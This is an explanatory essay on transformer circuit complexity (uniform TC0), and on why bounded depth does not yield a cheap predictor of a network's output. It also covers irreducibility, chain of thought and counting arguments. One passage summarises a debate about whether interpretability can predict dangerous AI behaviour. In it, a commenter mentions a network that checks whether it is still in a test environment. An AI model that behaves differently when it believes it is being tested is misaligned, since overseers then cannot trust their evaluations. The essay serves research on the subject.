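# Why membership in a small circuit class does not imply a cheap predictor of a neural network

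## What does it mean for a transformer to lie in a small circuit class?

Circuit complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science, measures how hard a function is by the logic circuits that can compute it. Researchers have recently applied it to the transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all large language models. Their best-known result is that transformers, under an assumption about the precision of their arithmetic, belong to uniform TC0, a class of functions that very shallow circuits can compute. Whether this means someone could work out a transformer's output without running it depends on what the class measures.

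### Circuits, families and classes

A circuit is a fixed network of gates, without loops, that maps input bits to output bits. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a NOT gate flips a single bit. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Strobl (2023), in *Average-Hard Attention Transformers are Constant-Depth Uniform Threshold Circuits*, gives the example of the exclusive-or of two bits, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One AND gate outputs 1 if only the first bit is 1, another outputs 1 if only the second is, and an OR gate combines the two results. With the two NOT gates this requires, the circuit has five gates (seven nodes if the inputs are counted, as Strobl does) and depth 3. London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity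 of Constant-Depth Transformers*, explain that depth corresponds roughly to time on a machine with unlimited parallel hardware, while width corresponds to the resources that each level needs.

A circuit has a fixed number of input wires, so a function on strings of every length needs a circuit family, with one circuit for each input length n. Circuit classes group functions by how the size and depth of their circuit families grow with n. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) defines the two classes used here. AC0 contains the functions that families of constant depth and polynomial size (at most about n^k gates for some fixed k) can compute with AND, OR and NOT gates, where a gate may have any number of inputs. TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1.

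A three-input majority gate becomes an AND gate if one input is fixed at 0, and an OR gate if that input is fixed at 1 (Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar, 2026, *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers*). With enough fixed inputs, a larger majority gate can test whether at least k of n bits are 1, for any k. A gate that performs this test is called a threshold gate, and circuits made of these gates are called threshold circuits.

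Parity shows how much threshold gates add. The parity of n bits is 1 when the number of ones is odd. For n = 1,000, the obvious shallow circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates has one AND gate for each input pattern with an odd number of ones, which makes 2^999 AND gates. Smaller circuits exist, but Furst, Saxe and Sipser, and Ajtai, proved in the early 1980s that neither parity nor majority is in AC0, so at any fixed depth the number of gates must grow faster than any polynomial in n. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) uses this result as its standard example of a hard task for AC0. Threshold gates allow a much smaller circuit. For each odd k from 1 to 999, one gate tests for at least k ones, another tests for at most k, and an AND gate joins the two. A final OR gate combines the 500 results, giving a circuit with 1,501 gates and depth 3.

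The definition so far allows the circuits for different input lengths to be unrelated, so a circuit family can "solve" a problem that no algorithm can solve. For example, the circuit for length n could always output 1 if the nth computer program eventually halts, and 0 if it does not. Uniformity rules this out by requiring one small program that, given n, generates the circuit for length n. In a logspace-uniform family, that program uses working memory proportional to log n, which is enough for a few counters. DLOGTIME uniformity is stricter and requires a program that can check facts about individual gates and wires in time proportional to log n. Uniformity limits how the circuits may vary from one length to the next, but it does not specify how much computation it takes to run any of them.

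Describing these classes as "small" is partly conjecture. AC0 is strictly smaller than TC0, but in August 2026 Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed it as open whether TC0 is smaller than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time.

### A forward pass

A transformer takes text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token, together with its position, becomes a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, several attention heads run in parallel. A head compares the vector at position i with the vector at every position j, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and outputs the average of the vectors weighted by those shares. Another function, the same at every position, combines the heads' outputs with the old vector to produce a new one. After the last layer, the network computes its output from the vector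 at the final position. The output is a yes or no in most of the formal work and the next token in a language model. Training sets the weights, which are the numbers that define all these functions, and they do not change afterwards. One run from tokens to output is called a forward pass.

In symbols, with $h_j$ for the vector at position j and $s$ for the comparison, a head computes

$$a_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{s(h_i,h_j)}{Z_i}\,h_j, \qquad Z_i=\sum_{j=1}^{n} s(h_i,h_j).$$

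### The theorem and why it holds

The central result comes from Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. They consider transformers with c log n bits of precision, where n is the number of tokens and c is a constant. Every vector and every intermediate result must fit in that many bits, and the network's component functions must be computable in working memory of the same order. For any such transformer with d layers, they prove, a logspace-uniform family of threshold circuits computes the same output at depth

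$$3 + (9 + 2d_\oplus)\,d.$$

Here $d_\oplus$ is the depth of a threshold circuit that adds n numbers of c log n bits each, and it does not depend on n. The depth of the whole circuit is therefore also constant, and since its size is polynomial, the transformer is in uniform TC0.

The proof uses two facts. The first is that a small circuit can compute any function of c log n bits. Such a function has only 2^(c log n) = n^c possible inputs, so a circuit can hold its complete lookup table, with one AND gate for each possible input and one OR gate for each output bit. This circuit has depth 3 and, for m output bits, at most n^c + c log n + m gates.

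The other fact concerns sums over the whole input, which a table of this kind cannot handle because they involve all n positions at once. Merrill and Sabharwal store each number in floating point, as a mantissa and an exponent. Their circuit rescales the n numbers to integers, adds the integers exactly, and rounds the total to c log n bits. The integers can be up to c log n + 2n^c bits long, which is polynomial in n, and complexity theorists already knew how to add polynomially many integers of polynomial length with constant-depth threshold circuits. The term $d_\oplus$ covers the whole procedure, including rescaling and rounding. Only this step of the proof needs threshold gates.

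A layer then comes apart into five steps, each of one kind or the other.

| Step | Takes as input | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Score for each pair of positions | two vectors | 3 |
| Total of the scores, $Z_i$ | n scores | $d_\oplus$ |
| Each vector times its share | a score, the total, a vector | 3 |
| Sum of the weighted vectors | n vectors | $d_\oplus$ |
| Combination of the heads | the heads' outputs, the old vector | 3 |

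The depths within one layer add up to 9 + 2$d_\oplus$. All positions and heads run in parallel, so they add gates but not depth. The initial token table has depth 3, so a network with $d$ layers has total depth $3 + d(9 + 2d_\oplus)$. For 96 layers, this is 867 + 192$d_\oplus$, whether the input has a hundred tokens or a million.

Proving uniformity takes more care but no new idea. A program with a few counters goes through the layers and positions in order and prints the gates. For each lookup table, it evaluates the function on every bit pattern to decide which wires to draw, so the component functions must also run in very little memory.

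### What stays fixed and what grows

The weights, the vocabulary, the number of layers and heads, and the constant c stay fixed as the input length n grows. The precision grows slowly with n, and doubling n adds c bits to each vector. Since the entire vector has to fit in c log n bits, a network with wide vectors needs a large c.

Real networks, by contrast, have fixed number formats and a maximum context length. A companion paper by Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, explains why the theory lets precision grow. With p-bit numbers, a head can give nonzero weight to at most 2^(2^p) positions, so it cannot average over all of a long enough input. This limit is around 10^8 tokens for one of the 16-bit formats in common use and 10^42 for the other, but only about 2,048 for an 8-bit format. Growing precision is thus the more faithful idealisation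 at ordinary lengths, but it is still an idealisation. Merrill and Sabharwal also caution that their bounds are asymptotic and do not rule out a practical transformer solving hard problems when n is small.

The theorem also covers a single forward pass. A language model that writes out intermediate reasoning feeds its own tokens back in and runs again. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Ceiling of a Task* that any constant number of passes still amounts to a shallow circuit, and that depth increases only if the length of the generated text grows with the input. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, one standard type of transformer can recognise exactly the languages decidable in polynomial time if it generates polynomially many tokens.

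### Later refinements

Most of the later work strengthens the result. In their logic paper Merrill and Sabharwal tightened the uniformity condition from logspace to DLOGTIME. They did so by translating the transformer into a single sentence of first-order logic with an added "for most positions" quantifier. Strobl proved logspace uniformity for average-hard attention, a simplified mechanism in which a head divides its weight equally among the top-scoring positions. (A head restricted to one position is weaker still, and stays within AC0.)

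Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, removed most of the dependence on low precision. Softmax attention stays in DLOGTIME-uniform TC0 with polynomially many bits per number, and so does any approximation of an exact softmax transformer whose final error is as small as 2 to the minus a polynomial in n. Average-hard attention needs no approximation, provided the weights are rational and the network omits layer normalisation, a common rescaling step. These precisions are far higher than anything practical, so the results show that transformers are not in the class merely because of low-precision rounding.

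These results are all upper bounds, and plain transformers probably cannot compute everything in these classes. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) explains that an exact match is unlikely because attention compares pairs of positions, so its parallel work grows as n² for an input of length n, whereas TC0 allows circuits of any polynomial size. London and Kanade showed that when the input is padded with polynomially many filler symbols, transformers compute exactly TC0 with logarithmic precision and exactly AC0 with constant precision. Svete and colleagues found that these matches do not depend on the type of attention or the width of the vectors, as long as each position has at least on the order of log n bits. Both results allow the transformer to change with the input length, under a uniformity condition like the one for circuits.

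In October 2026, Altabaa and colleagues still gave DLOGTIME-uniform TC0 as the upper bound for unpadded transformers and conjectured that this bound is loose. They also trained small transformers on tasks from the theory. Parity is in TC0, but their networks could not fit it even on the training data, so membership in the class is a poor guide to what training will find.

### The question of a cheap predictor

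A corollary in Merrill and Sabharwal's logic paper states that, for any transformer covered by the theorem and any input, there are two integers a and b such that the network's output is a particular binary digit of a divided by b. Once a and b are known, a single division gives the output, but they depend on both the network and the input, and someone has to compute them. This leaves open whether the theorem, in this form or any other, gives a way to predict a given network's output with less computation than running it.

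A cheap predictor is a procedure that gives a network's output, exactly or within a stated error, for much less work than running the network. Work means the total number of elementary operations, however many of them run at once. It is only one of the things people have in mind when they call a network simple, and three tests keep them apart:

- Is the description shorter? The predictor should take fewer bits to write down than the network's weights.
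- Is there less work? Each prediction should take fewer operations than a forward pass. Preprocessing, which is work done once on the weights before any input arrives, does not count against it.
- Is the latency lower? The predictor should need fewer steps that have to happen one after another.

The parity of 1,000 bits shows how much the answers can differ. Chaining 999 copies of the exclusive-or circuit uses 4,995 gates and has depth 2,997. Arranging the same copies as a balanced tree keeps the gate count the same and cuts the depth to 30. The threshold circuit cuts the depth to 3, but each of its thousand threshold gates takes a thousand inputs, so it has about a million wires, compared with about 8,000 in the tree. All three circuits compute a function that can be described in one line, "count the ones and check whether the total is odd." A stored table of arbitrary answers needs only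 one quick lookup per prediction, but its description is as long as the table.

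## Why does bounded depth not bound the work or the length of the description?

Merrill and Sabharwal describe the transformers in their theorem as "computationally shallow", but a shallow network need not be simple or have a cheap predictor. The inference fails because of what depth measures, what "polynomial" permits, the order of the theorem's quantifiers, and what the program behind a uniform family contains.

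### Latency and work

Take a language model with 7 billion weights and 32 layers, reading a prompt of 1,000 tokens. The theorem's formula gives it a circuit of depth

$$3 + 32\,(9 + 2d_\oplus) = 291 + 64\,d_\oplus.$$

Running the model takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token. With 7 × 10^9 weights and 1,000 tokens, that is about 2 × 7 × 10^9 × 1,000 = 1.4 × 10^13 operations. Comparing positions in the attention heads adds roughly 4% if each vector holds 4,096 numbers, a common width for networks of this size.

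The number of weights does not appear in the formula, so a network with ten times as many weights in the same 32 layers has the same depth but takes ten times the work. A longer prompt also leaves the depth unchanged but adds work. At a million tokens, the weights account for 1.4 × 10^16 operations, and the comparisons between positions, which grow with the square of the prompt's length, add about 5 × 10^17.

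Depth measures latency. Merrill and Sabharwal describe TC0 as the problems that a machine can solve in constant time "with enough parallel processors", but the number of processors, and so the total work, can be very large. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second needs at least 14 milliseconds for the 1,000-token prompt, however shallow the circuit. A predictor that uses little compute would have to avoid most of those operations, and we can't tell from the depth whether that is possible.

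The figure of 1.4 × 10^13 is the count for the standard method of matrix multiplication, which takes about N³ operations for two N × N matrices, and it is not a lower bound. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that OpenAI proved in November 2026 that the best possible exponent is exactly 2.25. For N = 4,096, N³ is 512 times N^2.25, although the constant factors that the exponent omits may cancel much of the gain at practical sizes. Any such saving would apply to every network with matrices of that size, whatever its weights, and is unrelated to the circuit's depth.

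### Polynomial size

The theorem limits the number of gates to a polynomial in n. But a polynomial can have any exponent and constant factor, so 10^100 × n and n^1,000 both qualify.

The circuit in Merrill and Sabharwal's proof shows how large the exponent in a polynomial size bound can get. Its lookup tables take whole vectors of c log n bits as input. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has 65,536 bits. When n is 1,000, log n is about 10 in base 2, so c has to be about 6,600. The attention score for a pair of positions depends on two vectors, or 131,072 bits, so its table can need 2^131,072 AND gates, which is about 10^39,457. This count is polynomial in n, with an exponent of roughly 13,000.

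Translating the arithmetic directly into gates gives a far smaller circuit than this one, which has 10^39,457 gates. A multiplier for 16-bit numbers takes somewhat more than a thousand gates, so the whole forward pass takes around 10^16. If threshold circuits handle the sums over positions, this smaller circuit also has constant depth and polynomial size as n grows, so the theorem does not distinguish between the two. A predictor that needed much less computation than the forward pass might use, say, 10^13 gates instead of 10^16, and the bound is too coarse to separate those sizes.

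### The order of the quantifiers

It is tempting to hear the theorem as "a small circuit can replace every transformer", with "small" meaning smaller than the transformer. Written out, the part about size is

$$\forall T\;\exists C\;\exists k\;\forall n \ge 2:\quad \mathrm{size}(C_n) \le n^k,$$

where T is the transformer and C the circuit family that computes it. Cheap prediction would need a different statement:

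$$\forall T\;\exists C\;\forall n:\quad \mathrm{size}(C_n) \ll \mathrm{work}(T, n).$$

In the theorem, the circuit family and the exponent k are chosen after the transformer T, so they may depend on its width, its heads and all its weights. The bound does not include the compute needed to run T. Translating T directly into gates already satisfies the bound, so the theorem would hold even if no circuit smaller than T computed the same function.

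The depth bound also holds for networks with trivial predictors. If all the weights that produce the final output are set to zero, the 7-billion-weight model gives the same answer to every prompt. Predicting that answer takes no work, yet the theorem assigns the altered network the same depth as the original. Class membership doesn't show how common each kind of network is among small circuits, which would take a counting argument to determine.

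### What uniformity describes

Uniformity seems more relevant to the length of the description, because it requires a single program to generate the entire family of circuits. That program's length stays constant as n grows, but the constant can be large.

In Merrill and Sabharwal's proof, the program fills in the lookup tables by running the transformer's functions, so it must contain the weights. Seven billion 16-bit weights take up 14 gigabytes. The logarithmic memory limit allows this because it applies only to the machine's scratch space, not to the program text.

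The generating program is therefore slightly longer than the network's own file. Merrill and Sabharwal note that without uniformity, the description of the whole family is infinitely long. Uniformity reduces it to slightly more than 14 gigabytes for the example network. The generating program for parity is only a few lines long because parity itself has a short description.

A short description would not guarantee that prediction takes little work either. Merrill and Sabharwal also construct, for any chosen depth, a transformer that reads a threshold circuit and its input bits from the prompt and returns the circuit's output. The rules for setting its weights fit in a few pages, but predicting its answer to every prompt requires the ability to evaluate every circuit of that depth that fits in the prompt.

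### One network is a finite function

So far we have assumed that the network accepts inputs of any length. Kolaitis and Sengupta call this a useful abstraction and give 256,000 tokens as an example of a real maximum. With a maximum length, there are only finitely many possible inputs. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 10^4,477 prompts of 1,000 tokens, and a table with the answer to each is a circuit of depth 3. A circuit family that uses such a table for each length up to the maximum, and outputs 0 for anything longer, has size bounded by a constant.

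Every finite function, including perfect play in chess, belongs to AC0 and TC0 for this trivial reason. Membership is informative only for a rule that extends to inputs of every length. Determining whether a particular network has a smaller equivalent at its actual size requires an instance-level result, which states how many gates or operations that one function needs.

### Computational irreducibility

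The idea that some processes have no shortcut is older than the transformer. In the 1980s the physicist Stephen Wolfram studied cellular automata. The simplest are rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules. It takes about a million cell updates to get from a single black cell to row 1,000 one row at a time. Rule 158 has a shortcut. With 1 for black and 0 for white, row 1,000 is the block 1110 repeated 500 times, followed by a 1. Under rule 30 the rows look random, with no obvious pattern to exploit. Wolfram called a process "computationally irreducible" if the only way to know step n is to go through the n − 1 steps before it, and he conjectured that most processes are like this.

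*Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) shows that the definition is too strict if taken literally. A program could compute slightly altered versions of all the steps and convert only the last one into the true answer. It would depart from the original path without skipping any steps.

Their formal definition allows for this. Let f be a function from natural numbers to natural numbers, such as the number that encodes row n of an automaton. An enumerating machine for f computes f(1), f(2) and so on up to f(n), in that order. Write T*(n) for the time that the fastest such machine takes. Another machine M counts as an approximation of an enumerating machine if, on its way to the answer, it writes down intermediate results r_1, r_2, …, r_n from which a single fixed program P can recover f(1), f(2), …, f(n). Each recovery has to be quick. The time F(n) that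 P needs must satisfy

$$F(n) = o\!\left(\frac{T^*(n)}{n}\right),$$

so that it becomes negligible next to the average time that the enumeration spends on each value. The function f is computationally irreducible if every machine that computes it is an approximation in this sense.

Zwirn and Delahaye then prove that no program for an irreducible function can be faster than step-by-step enumeration by more than a constant factor. If M computes f, running P on each intermediate result as M produces it turns M into an enumerating machine. The n conversions take a share of T*(n) that shrinks to zero as n grows. If M were much faster than T*(n), the converted machine would be too, and T*(n) would not be the time of the fastest enumeration.

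*Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (Zwirn, 2013) separates two conditions in the definition of computational irreducibility: computing a value must take as long as the full enumeration, and the computation must pass through the earlier values. A function could meet the first condition without meeting the second, and it would then not be irreducible. This makes irreducibility hard to establish. Zwirn and Delahaye list Rule 30, the factorial function and the nth prime number as candidates, but *Explaining Emergence* (Zwirn, 2023) still describes proving that any computationally irreducible function exists as an open problem.

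Irreducibility fits a single forward pass poorly because it concerns a growing number of sequential steps, and the example network has 32 layers whether the prompt is short or long. Each layer performs about 4 × 10^11 operations, so almost all the work happens within a step. The definition is also uninformative for any finite computation, since Zwirn and Delahaye remark that the fastest program is always one that simply prints the answer. For one pass, it is more useful to ask how much of the work can be avoided.

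### Generating many tokens

Sequential steps do build up when a model writes a long text, because it runs one pass per token and each pass takes the earlier tokens as input. After 10,000 tokens, the example network has run 320,000 layers in sequence. Wolfram's question then applies in its original form, which is whether anyone can predict token 10,000 without generating the 9,999 tokens before it.

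How much a chain of thought (intermediate tokens that a model writes before its answer) adds to a transformer's power depends on the chain's length. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that log-precision transformers with softmax attention remain in TC0 when they write about log n intermediate tokens. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) proves that with a chain proportional to n, a transformer can solve only problems that an ordinary computer can solve in roughly n² steps. With polynomially long chains, one standard type of transformer can solve exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time, a class called P. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows more directly that a transformer with T(n) tokens can carry out any circuit of T(n) gates, however deep. In an experiment from the same paper, transformers trained to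 compose a long sequence of permutations of five objects mostly had an accuracy of around 20% without a chain of thought, the same as guessing.

A looped transformer adds steps without writing tokens, by sending its vectors through the same layers repeatedly. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), it can reproduce any deterministic chain of thought in as many loops as the chain has tokens.

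For complexity classes as a whole, whether these steps can be skipped is the question of P versus NC. NC contains the problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve with depth at most a fixed power of log n. A typical hard case is deciding whether a list of if-then rules, starting from some known facts, leads to a contradiction (Horn-clause satisfiability). A chain of thought can derive one new fact at a time, but each fact may depend on the one before. If P = NC, this problem and every other problem that polynomially long chains solve has a circuit that eliminates almost all of the sequential steps. If P ≠ NC, as most complexity theorists expect, no polynomial amount of parallel hardware can shorten the derivation that much in general.

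No one has proved either answer. A proof of P ≠ NC would also settle whether TC0 is smaller than P, because TC0 lies inside NC. The major complexity results of October and November 2026, new satisfiability algorithms and the separation of VP from VNP (an algebraic relative of P versus NP), are not about removing sequential steps. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*, from 3 December, discusses both results and explains that P versus NP itself remains open.

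Resolving P versus NC would still leave much unknown about a given model. If P = NC, shallow circuits would reduce latency, but they might require more total work because they could be far larger than the chain they replace. If P ≠ NC, some chains could not be compressed into shallow circuits of polynomial size as inputs grow. Even so, much of what a language model writes is easy to guess. Speculative decoding exploits this by having a small model draft several tokens, which the large model then checks in a single pass.

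### The interpretability debate

Interpretability research examines a neural network's weights and internal activity to explain what it does, partly in the hope of predicting dangerous behaviour before it occurs. *The limited upside of interpretability*, a forum post about future general-purpose AI systems, uses computational irreducibility to argue that this will mostly fail. It compares such systems to ecosystems, which ecologists have described as irreducible because their parts interact in so many ways and keep producing new situations. If an AI agent in its environment is similar, the most efficient way to learn what it will do is to run it in that exact environment, and studying its internals cannot replace the run. Simplified models may still give reliable but limited predictions. The post cites the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate the brain from its neurons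 up, as a warning. It recommends simple safety measures instead, such as restricting an AI system's actions.

Wolfram's 2024 essay *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* reaches a related conclusion from experiments with very small systems. He built grids in which each cell follows one of two simple rules, and trained them by switching the rule of one random cell at a time and discarding any switch that made the result worse. After 50,000 attempts, one grid came close to computing a chosen function. He could not identify a mechanism in this grid or in most of the others, which seemed to work by happening on complicated behaviour that fitted the goal. He infers that training picks out computationally irreducible processes and that there will usually be no general explanation of how a trained system works. He sees a fundamental tradeoff between predictability and computation, in which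 a system whose behaviour people can know in advance cannot make full use of computation. He allows one loophole, which is that every irreducible system contains "pockets" of reducibility, although these may not concern anything that people care about.

Commenters on the forum post mostly accepted that exact prediction is out of reach but denied that safety depends on it. One gave the example of the chess program AlphaZero. Nobody can predict its moves without running it, but someone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. Detailed study of a network might similarly answer a coarse question, such as whether it checks that it is still in a test environment. Another objected that the argument proves too much, because it would also apply to people, whom we predict quite well from their goals and habits. The poster agreed and said the intended point was how hard it is to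 read intentions off a brain. A third thought a yes-or-no property was the wrong tool, since systems are predictable to different degrees, with chemistry near one end and ecology near the other. Others noted that researchers can read every weight of a network, repeat experiments on identical copies and change any part at will, none of which neuroscientists can do with a brain. In defense of the post, one commenter replied that these answers consider only dangers visible inside the network, while the post is about the network together with a world too large to simulate.

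The objection about coarse predictions is good but has limits. Israeli and Goldenfeld, whose work Zwirn's 2013 paper discusses, found that they could predict large-scale properties of some automata that have no apparent shortcut, but the same approach did not seem to work on Rule 30. A coarse question can even be harder than a detailed one. In Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton, running it for 1,000 steps gives the exact pattern at that point, but no algorithm can decide for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out.

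Wolfram's evidence for irreducibility is also weaker than his conclusion, because a system can be hard to understand by looking at it and still have a shortcut. One of his training goals was a pattern that survives for exactly 50 steps. He could reach it by hand with a single well-placed cell of the second rule, but the random search normally found a much more tangled solution. For that goal, the tangled grid has a simple equivalent. The grids trained to compute a function can also be predicted with little computation, at least on inputs like those in training, by evaluating the function itself. On other inputs their output was less regular, and the function predicts it less reliably.

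The TC0 theorem is not evidence that a transformer contains something simple to find, because it holds for every setting of the weights, including the random numbers that a network starts with before training. It doesn't support irreducibility either, since it limits a single pass to a constant number of sequential steps. The theorem also does not cover the agent that the post describes, which runs for many passes and reacts to its surroundings. Moving to the larger class P would not decide the matter, since computing row n of rule 158 and computing row n of rule 30 are both in P, but only rule 158 has a known shortcut.

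## Do most small circuits have a shorter description or a cheaper equivalent?

Some of the networks that the TC0 theorem covers have trivial predictors, but the theorem doesn't show how common such networks are. Counting can answer this kind of question. In 1949 Claude Shannon showed that most functions have no small circuit, because there are far more functions than small circuits. The same argument works inside TC0, where most functions with a circuit of a given size have none that is much smaller.

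### Counting functions and circuits

A function from m bits to one bit has a truth table with 2^m rows, one for each input. The output in each row is 0 or 1, so there are 2^(2^m) such functions. Three input bits give 2^8 = 256 functions, which is why Wolfram had 256 rules to study. Thirty input bits give 2 to the power of about 1.07 × 10^9.

Now take circuits with s gates of two inputs each. To specify a gate, choose two wires from the m inputs and the outputs of the s gates, and then one of the 16 functions of two bits. That allows fewer than 8(m + s)² choices per gate, and so fewer than (8(m + s)²)^s for the whole circuit. The numbering of the gates makes no difference to what the circuit computes, so this count includes each circuit s! times. After dividing by s! and taking logarithms (to base 2, as throughout), we get, for s much larger than m,

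$$\log(\text{number of circuits}) \lesssim s\,(\log s + 4.4).$$

There are 2^(2^m) functions on m bits, so circuits of size s can compute all of them only if there are at least that many circuits, which happens at about s = 2^m/m. Circuits just below that size compute only a tiny fraction of the functions, because a small drop in the exponent divides the number of circuits by a large factor. For example, if there are at most 2^(2^m − 100) circuits, they compute at most one function in 2^100. *Separating Circuits* (2021) states that a fraction of functions tending to 1 as m grows need at least (2^m/m)(1 − O(log m/m)) gates.

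Frandsen and Miltersen (2005), in *Reviewing Bounds on the Circuit Size of the Hardest Functions*, reach a slightly sharper bound by rewriting each circuit as a program for a stack machine, which takes its operands from the top of a stack. A program with s operations needs s + 1 instructions that push a bit onto the stack, and only these contain an address, so (s + 1)(7 + log(m + s)) bits describe the circuit. Yamamoto, in *A tighter lower bound on the circuit size*, later doubled the leading correction term.

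Oleg Lupanov showed in 1958 that 2^m/m gates are also enough, up to a factor that tends to 1 as m grows, for every function on m bits. His construction, which Frandsen and Miltersen give step by step, saves gates by using repetitions that every large truth table must contain. For m = 30, one can split the input into 9 bits and 21 bits, write the truth table as a grid with 2^9 = 512 rows and 2^21 (about 2.1 million) columns, and cut the grid into 32 bands of 16 rows. Within a band, each column holds one of only 65,536 possible 16-bit patterns, so many columns must share a pattern. For each pattern, OR gates join the columns that share it, and further gates check whether the pattern has a 1 in the row that the first 9 bits select. The OR gates number at most one per column in each band, or 6.7 × 10^7 in total, which is one for every 16 entries in the table. The rest of the circuit adds about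 10^7 gates, so any function of 30 bits has a circuit of about 7.8 × 10^7 gates.

### A random table inside the small class

This argument extends to AC0 and TC0 through a function that reads only the first c log n of its n input bits and looks up its answer in a random table. The table has 2^(c log n) = n^c entries. A depth-two circuit (not counting NOT gates on the inputs) can compute the function with one AND gate for each entry that is 1 and a single OR gate that combines them, about n^c/2 gates in total. The size is polynomial and the depth is constant, so a family of such functions is in AC0, and therefore also in TC0, which contains AC0.

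With n = 1,024 and c = 3, the function reads 30 bits and its table has 1,024³ = 2^30 entries, or about 10^9. The depth-two circuit has about 5.4 × 10^8 AND gates, and Lupanov's has 7.8 × 10^7 two-input gates. By the count above, all but a fraction 2^(−10,000,000) of such tables require at least 3.6 × 10^7 gates. The count applies to circuits of any depth, so using a deeper circuit would not lower this bound.

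A family with a new random table for every n is not uniform, since no finite program can contain infinitely many random tables. But the bound holds at each length separately, and a finite program can contain the table for any one length. The classes also allow gates with any number of inputs. A majority gate with k inputs can be replaced by about 5k two-input gates that add the bits and compare the total with k/2. A threshold circuit for a typical table therefore needs at least about 7 million wires. It may have far fewer gates, because one gate can take thousands of wires.

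Of the functions that circuits of at most 7.8 × 10^7 gates can compute, almost none can be computed with fewer than 3.6 × 10^7 gates, a little under half as many. Circuits within the larger limit compute all 2^(2^30) of the tables, while circuits below the smaller one compute only a vanishing fraction of that number of functions, even if they can read all 1,024 input bits.

A typical function needs a large circuit even if the circuit is allowed to make errors. *Most Juntas Saturate the Hardcore Lemma* (2025) extends the count to circuits that only correlate with a function. A junta is a function that depends on only a few of its inputs, like the one here. A circuit that always outputs 0 agrees with a random table on about half the inputs. The same kind of count shows that, for a typical 30-bit table, a circuit needs about 330,000 gates to agree on 55% of inputs and about 20 million to agree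 on 90%. Andreev, Clementi and Rolim found a construction that matches the bound for every function, up to constant factors, so these sizes are close to the best possible.

### A stored table answers in one step

The random table takes up 2^30 bits, or 134 megabytes. A computer with the table in memory can use the 30 input bits as an address and fetch the answer in a single access. Evaluating the function this way takes almost no work, even though a circuit for it needs 36 million gates.

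A circuit has no memory, so it must contain gates for every part of the table, and all of them count towards its size even though any one input depends on a single entry. A computer can keep the table in storage and process only the entry it needs. The counting argument therefore gives a lower bound on description length, and through it on circuit size, but not on running time for a machine with stored tables. A machine with 2^30 bits of storage can answer any input with one look-up, but a machine with much less will get some answers wrong for almost every table, however long it runs.

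A lookup table soon becomes impractical as a predictor of a neural network. Filling it requires running the network once per entry, and each extra input bit doubles the table's size. A table for 60 input bits would need 144 petabytes, and a prompt of 1,000 tokens has more than 10,000 bits.

A short description, however, need not make evaluation faster. A program of a few kilobytes can expand a 256-bit seed into 7 billion pseudorandom weights. The program and seed fully describe a network as large as the example in the previous section, but knowing them gives no obvious way to skip any of the 1.4 × 10^13 operations that a 1,000-token prompt requires. A counting argument cannot rule out a faster method, because there are only 2^256 seeds and there are enough circuits of a few dozen gates to assign a different one to each.

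Seeds can also produce tables that look typical but have small circuits. For example, suppose we fill the 30-bit table by encrypting each row number with a standard cipher under a fixed key and keeping one bit of the result. The entries look random, but a circuit with some tens of thousands of gates can compute any of them from its row number. The counting argument does not identify which tables need large circuits.

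### One linear layer

Most of the computation in a forward pass is multiplying vectors by fixed weight matrices. In the simplest version, all weights and inputs are 0 or 1, and each output bit is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the inputs that its row of the matrix selects. There are 2^(N²) binary N × N matrices, so by the same counting argument most of them need on the order of N²/log N gates. For N = 4,096, the bound is about 700,000 gates, while computing each output separately takes about 8.4 million XORs.

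A circuit can get close to this bound by dividing the 4,096 inputs into 410 blocks of at most ten bits and computing the XOR of every subset of each block. Each XOR takes one gate, because it adds one bit to the XOR of a smaller subset, so this step takes about 420,000 gates. Each output then XORs together one result from every block, which takes 409 gates per output, or about 1.7 million for all outputs. The total is about 2.1 million gates. *Complexity of Linear Boolean Operators* (Jukna and Sergeev, 2013) opens its survey of general upper bounds with a decomposition by Lupanov, which also achieves the order N²/log N.

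The blocks do not depend on the input, so a predictor could prepare tables for them in advance. *Matrix-Vector Multiplication in Sub-Quadratic Time (Some Preprocessing Required)* (Williams, 2007) does this on an ordinary machine for products that use AND and OR, and the method extends to any finite number system with suitable addition and multiplication. It cuts an N × N matrix into square blocks with sides of ε log N, for any ε between 0 and ½. For each possible value of a block of input bits, it stores the resulting contribution to every block of output bits. A product then takes one look-up per square block, plus a smaller amount of work to merge the results. Preprocessing takes on the order of N^(2+ε) steps, and each later product takes on the order of N²/(ε log N)². With N = 4,096 and blocks of 6 bits, a product needs about 470,000 look-ups instead of 17 million multiplications, after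 roughly 10^9 steps of preparation (ignoring constant factors).

Real weights benefit much less, because one 16-bit number has 65,536 possible values and a block of two needs a table with 4.3 billion rows. For number systems with infinitely many values, Williams cites a theorem by Shmuel Winograd that multiplying a general N×N matrix by a vector requires on the order of N² arithmetic operations.

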